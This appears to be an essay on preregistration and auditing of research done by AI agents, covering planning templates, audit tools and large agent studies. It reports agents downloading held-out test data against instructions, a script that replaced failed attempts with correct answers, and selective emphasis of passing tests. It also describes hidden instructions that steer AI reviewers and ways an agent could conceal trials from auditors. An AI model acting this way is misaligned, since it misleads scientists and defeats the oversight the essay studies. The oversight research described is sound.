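Preregistration means publicly committing to a hypothesis, a method and an analysis before collecting data. Clinical researchers have long done this, and the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov holds over half a million entries. Psychologists and economists took it up after a series of failed replications. In the best-known replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results.

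A plan for an agent has to cover more than a plan for a person, because the model and the prompt also affect the result. Vaccaro's template has entries for the exact model version, every prompt in full, the randomness settings, the limits on retries, the rule for discarding unusable answers, the main outcome, and the test that will decide the result. It also includes the number of prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. Vaccaro designed it for experiments in which agents are the subjects, but a plan for an agent that analyses data needs nearly all the same entries.

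Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment to show how much these choices matter. The experiment tested whether language models show anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect. A researcher could even pick versions in which three models agree and present that agreement as a robustness check.

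Software can enforce such a plan. Before the agent can read the test data, a program calculates a fingerprint of the plan and the judging code and publishes it in a registry with the date. The fingerprint is a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of either one, so anyone can later recalculate it from the files and see whether they changed. It reveals nothing about the plan, so a researcher can keep the idea private until the results are out. But someone could file 20 plans and reveal only the one that worked, so the registry must also show how many plans each person has filed.

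Publishing the criteria without the code leaves room for later changes. Torres (2026), in issue *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes a protein design competition in which an AI model chose the entries for laboratory testing. The organisers published the model's prompt but no documentation of the software that ran it, so a competitor could not check how the model had chosen.

A fixed plan gives up flexibility that can matter a great deal. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that works in rounds, with a scientist choosing or editing the hypothesis between them. In one project, the system searched data on what happens in immune cells when researchers reduce the activity of one gene at a time. In the fifth round, after several hypotheses had failed, it proposed that "relay genes", which both respond to many genes and influence many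 others, are unusually often linked to autoimmune disease. A plan written on the first day could not have included this hypothesis.

A plan could still have specified the tests after the fifth round before they were run. Relay genes were also strongly linked to inherited immune deficiencies, which supports the idea. The link to autoimmune disease did not appear in three cell lines from outside the immune system. Queen and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to immune cells, which is plausible, but a chance finding would also fail to appear there. Registering a prediction before that check would have settled which explanation the failure supported.

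Another compromise is to fix the criteria for success but let the agent change its methods. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes agents that predicted how quantum spins in diamond would respond to microwave pulses. The first experiment agreed with the prediction, but repeated reference measurements then showed that the signal had been drifting, so the agents treated the result as inconclusive. They revised the measurement protocol and kept the acceptance criteria, which the second experiment met. But each revision gives the agent another chance to pass by luck, so the plan should also limit the number of revisions.

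### Tools for reading the record

Few people will read tens of thousands of lines of logs and code, so researchers have built tools that use AI models to organise or search them.

ForkSCOPE maps the choices in a large set of analyses of the same question. A language model finds the passages in each script that contain a decision and links each decision to any sentence in the report that mentions it. It then groups equivalent decisions into options. It treats two options as rivals in the same fork if one competent analyst could not do both in one script.

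Balaji and colleagues ran it on 223 analyses of the football referee data, 204 by Claude agents and 19 by human teams. It found 3,946 decisions at 317 forks, 17 of which were both common and contested. The choice of how to estimate the standard errors was most strongly associated with the verdict. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the report. When earlier researchers sorted the agents' decisions into a fixed list of categories, a third of the items did not fit any of them.

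ForkSCOPE's map cost $804, about $3.60 per analysis. Repeated runs on identical input found between 281 and 317 forks, but two independent runs agreed on all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached. The viewer hides the direction in which each option pushes the result, so that users cannot choose an option because it gives the result they want. Balaji and colleagues have not yet tested it with users. The main limitation for detecting data snooping is that ForkSCOPE reads only the final script and report of each run, so it can show that other agents chose differently, but not whether this agent tried 50 versions and deleted 49.

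*Agentic Path Maps* presents a display for people who receive a single result. It shows alternative analyses in columns, with their estimates above and their choices below. In a preregistered study, 48 people with some statistical training stated their beliefs about a question before and after seeing either one analysis or several. The single analysis was always the most extreme of nine defensible ones. People who saw only that analysis moved further towards its result than people who also saw alternatives, by 0.28 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the result and 1 means adopting it completely.

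People who saw the alternatives also took over two minutes longer and found the task harder, and nine alternatives helped only slightly more than three. But few would have thought of the alternatives themselves, since only six of the 48 named a specific different model or control variable when asked what they would try next. The analyses came from a benchmark built by experts, so the study tested the display, not whether an agent can list its own alternatives fairly.

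DiscoveryAgent lets a scientist ask questions about the record of the research. It saves the state of the research after every request to a sub-agent and keeps every version of the code. An audit agent that did not take part in the research can search these files, trace a claim to its source or rerun an analysis.

Queen and colleagues tested the audit agents in two ways. They first took 50 claims from each of three research systems and altered 25 of each 50 to inflate the results. They then measured how well an AI auditor found the altered claims using the F1 score, which rewards catching them and penalises false alarms. The best auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.27 without any records. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the auditor without records must have missed most of the altered claims.

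The second test is the source of the claim that scientists find 14 times as many valid errors with audit agents as by manual review. Eight people each had one hour to find errors in an AI-generated paper to which the researchers had added false statements.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, saved records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
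| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

An advantage this large is unlikely to be pure luck, but its size is very uncertain. The factor of 14 compares 14 finds with one, so a second find by the first group would have halved it. The first group also lacked the saved records. The inserted errors misrepresented the code, the agent's logs, or both, so some may have been impossible to find from the code alone. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the audit agent from that of the records. Queen and colleagues built the system they tested and call the study preliminary.

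Both tests measured whether a report matches its records, but a report can match them perfectly even when its results were selected. In one altered report from another system, someone had removed a warning that the same validation data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it, which is data snooping. All three auditors missed the change because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

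Audit agents caught leakage in a real run. One traced a set of predictions to held-out test data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded against instructions, and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers returned to an earlier saved state, blocked the source and repeated the later rounds. The scientist on the gene project also noticed that the system tended to run many tests and emphasize the ones that passed strict filters, instead of presenting the work as exploratory.

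AI auditors also have weaknesses. Torres describes researchers who hid instructions in published figures to steer AI reviewers, and an agent could leave similar text in its own logs. A competitor in the protein design contest found that a separate reviewing agent helped but shared assumptions with the agents it reviewed.

### Trials that no record contains

Even a log of every run may not show how many trials an agent made. One script can loop over 1,000 versions of a model and print only the best, and the log will show a single run. An agent with direct access to the data can also calculate something in a temporary file and delete it. Sargsyan and Gencay prevent this by sending every test through a program that the agent cannot bypass, but the agent can then run only the tests the program allows. DiscoveryAgent saves the code and restricts access to files outside the workspace, so an auditor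 can find a loop over model versions but must still work out how many trials it contained.

Sub-agents and restarts split the count of attempts across sessions. DiscoveryAgent handles sub-agents by storing every request and reply in one tree. For separate runs, *Symposium* (2026) proposes a shared record where a community of agents publishes everything, including failed approaches and preliminary findings. The record is mainly meant to pass on the practical knowledge that laboratories usually keep in notebooks, but it would also let an overseer count attempts across agents. That count would be complete only if agents could not run experiments without publishing them.

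The user's own changes to the prompt are harder to capture, because they may happen in another window or on another account. Researchers using Vaccaro's template are asked to disclose these changes. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) calls for archives of every prompt and output, with timestamps and settings, in a form that software can analyse. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) presents a research workbench that packages the instructions, calculations and successive versions of a result into one file for others to inspect. All three rely on the user doing the whole search inside the recorded system.

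None of them covers separate teams who search the same public dataset. The error budget described earlier, which is tied to the dataset, would work only if the owner controls all access. That is possible for hospital records but not for share prices, which anyone can download. For such data, only evidence produced after the earlier searches is unaffected by them.

### Two large searches

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories checked one another's work. In autumn 2026, the agents spent 12 weeks writing 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Other agents recalculated headline findings from those files, and every claim they tested held up. The organisers gave null results the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6%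 of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. This low share is a good sign, because selective reporting would raise it.

The number ledger proves that a number came from a file, but it doesn't show how many experiments the agent ran to get it. Outsiders could try to reconstruct that count from the published archive, which includes code, data, reviews and chat logs.

Reviews at one journal confirm how little a reader can learn from a paper's text alone. One laboratory's agents founded the journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for about four cents each. Its referees, who saw only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the stored data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did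 24 of the 120 minor ones. The other major criticisms, about half, were wrong or did not matter to the conclusion.

When the referees were unavailable, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found that none of it matched the claims made. One script had replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own work, found that the benchmark's answers had leaked, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

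Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. Maier adds that this advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human ones, so the rigour may be due more to that process than to the agents.

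The second search used about 950 Claude agents to look for unknown biological systems in DNA data. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced in September that the agents had found one, with only high-level direction from scientists. The system contains repeats that resemble CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd repeated sequence and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

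A search that rewards unusual patterns will find some in any large collection of DNA, and similar-looking sequences may not work in similar ways. Biologists can check whether the pattern exists by looking for the same arrangement in related organisms that the agents did not search, but they need laboratory experiments to check whether it does anything. Anthropic described the results as early and the function as unknown, so no experiment, by Anthropic or anyone else, had established what the system does. By 8 October the announcement was causing a public dispute, as the title of Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) indicates.

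Anthropic's work on protein binders, proteins designed to attach to a chosen target, had stronger support. Two outside laboratories tested Claude's designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. A measurement made after the design is finished is new data, so it is informative even if nobody knows how many designs Claude discarded.

### What journals and funders could require

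Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which said in 2023 that chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy of the work. The humans who submit a paper are responsible for everything in it. This gives them a reason to check the work, but if they did not watch the search, they can vouch only for what they can inspect in its record.

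Several scholars therefore want rules about what researchers record and disclose. Vaccaro calls on journals, conferences and funders to make preregistration standard for experiments with AI agents. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* asks authors to archive full logs, specify the software and model versions, and state what others will be unable to reproduce. Ding and colleagues offer reviewers a checklist that links each disclosure to the error it would expose. Of the research systems they surveyed, 83% release code, but most do not release the seeds or traces needed to retrace a run. MoltJournal, an experimental preprint server for AI agents that Torres describes, puts every submission, review and decision in a public log, but the log omits trials run before submission.

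One objection is the cost of storing and reviewing the records. Long searches produce many gigabytes of files. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests keeping full reasoning traces and intermediate data at least temporarily, and deleting them later would limit the expense. Going by ForkSCOPE's $3.60 per analysis, an automated first reading is cheap, but an expert's time is expensive. Reproducing a run is also difficult if the AI company has withdrawn the model. Balaji and colleagues found that a provider may also point the same model name at a newer version.

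Confidentiality is a harder problem, because logs can contain patients' records, a company's trading ideas or a scientist's unpublished plans. A journal could ask researchers with confidential logs to publish only the number of trials and a fingerprint of the log, and to show the log itself to an editor or auditor who agrees to keep it private. Zhang's chained ledger would then let the auditor detect deleted entries, but not trials that were never logged. Readers would also have to trust the auditor.
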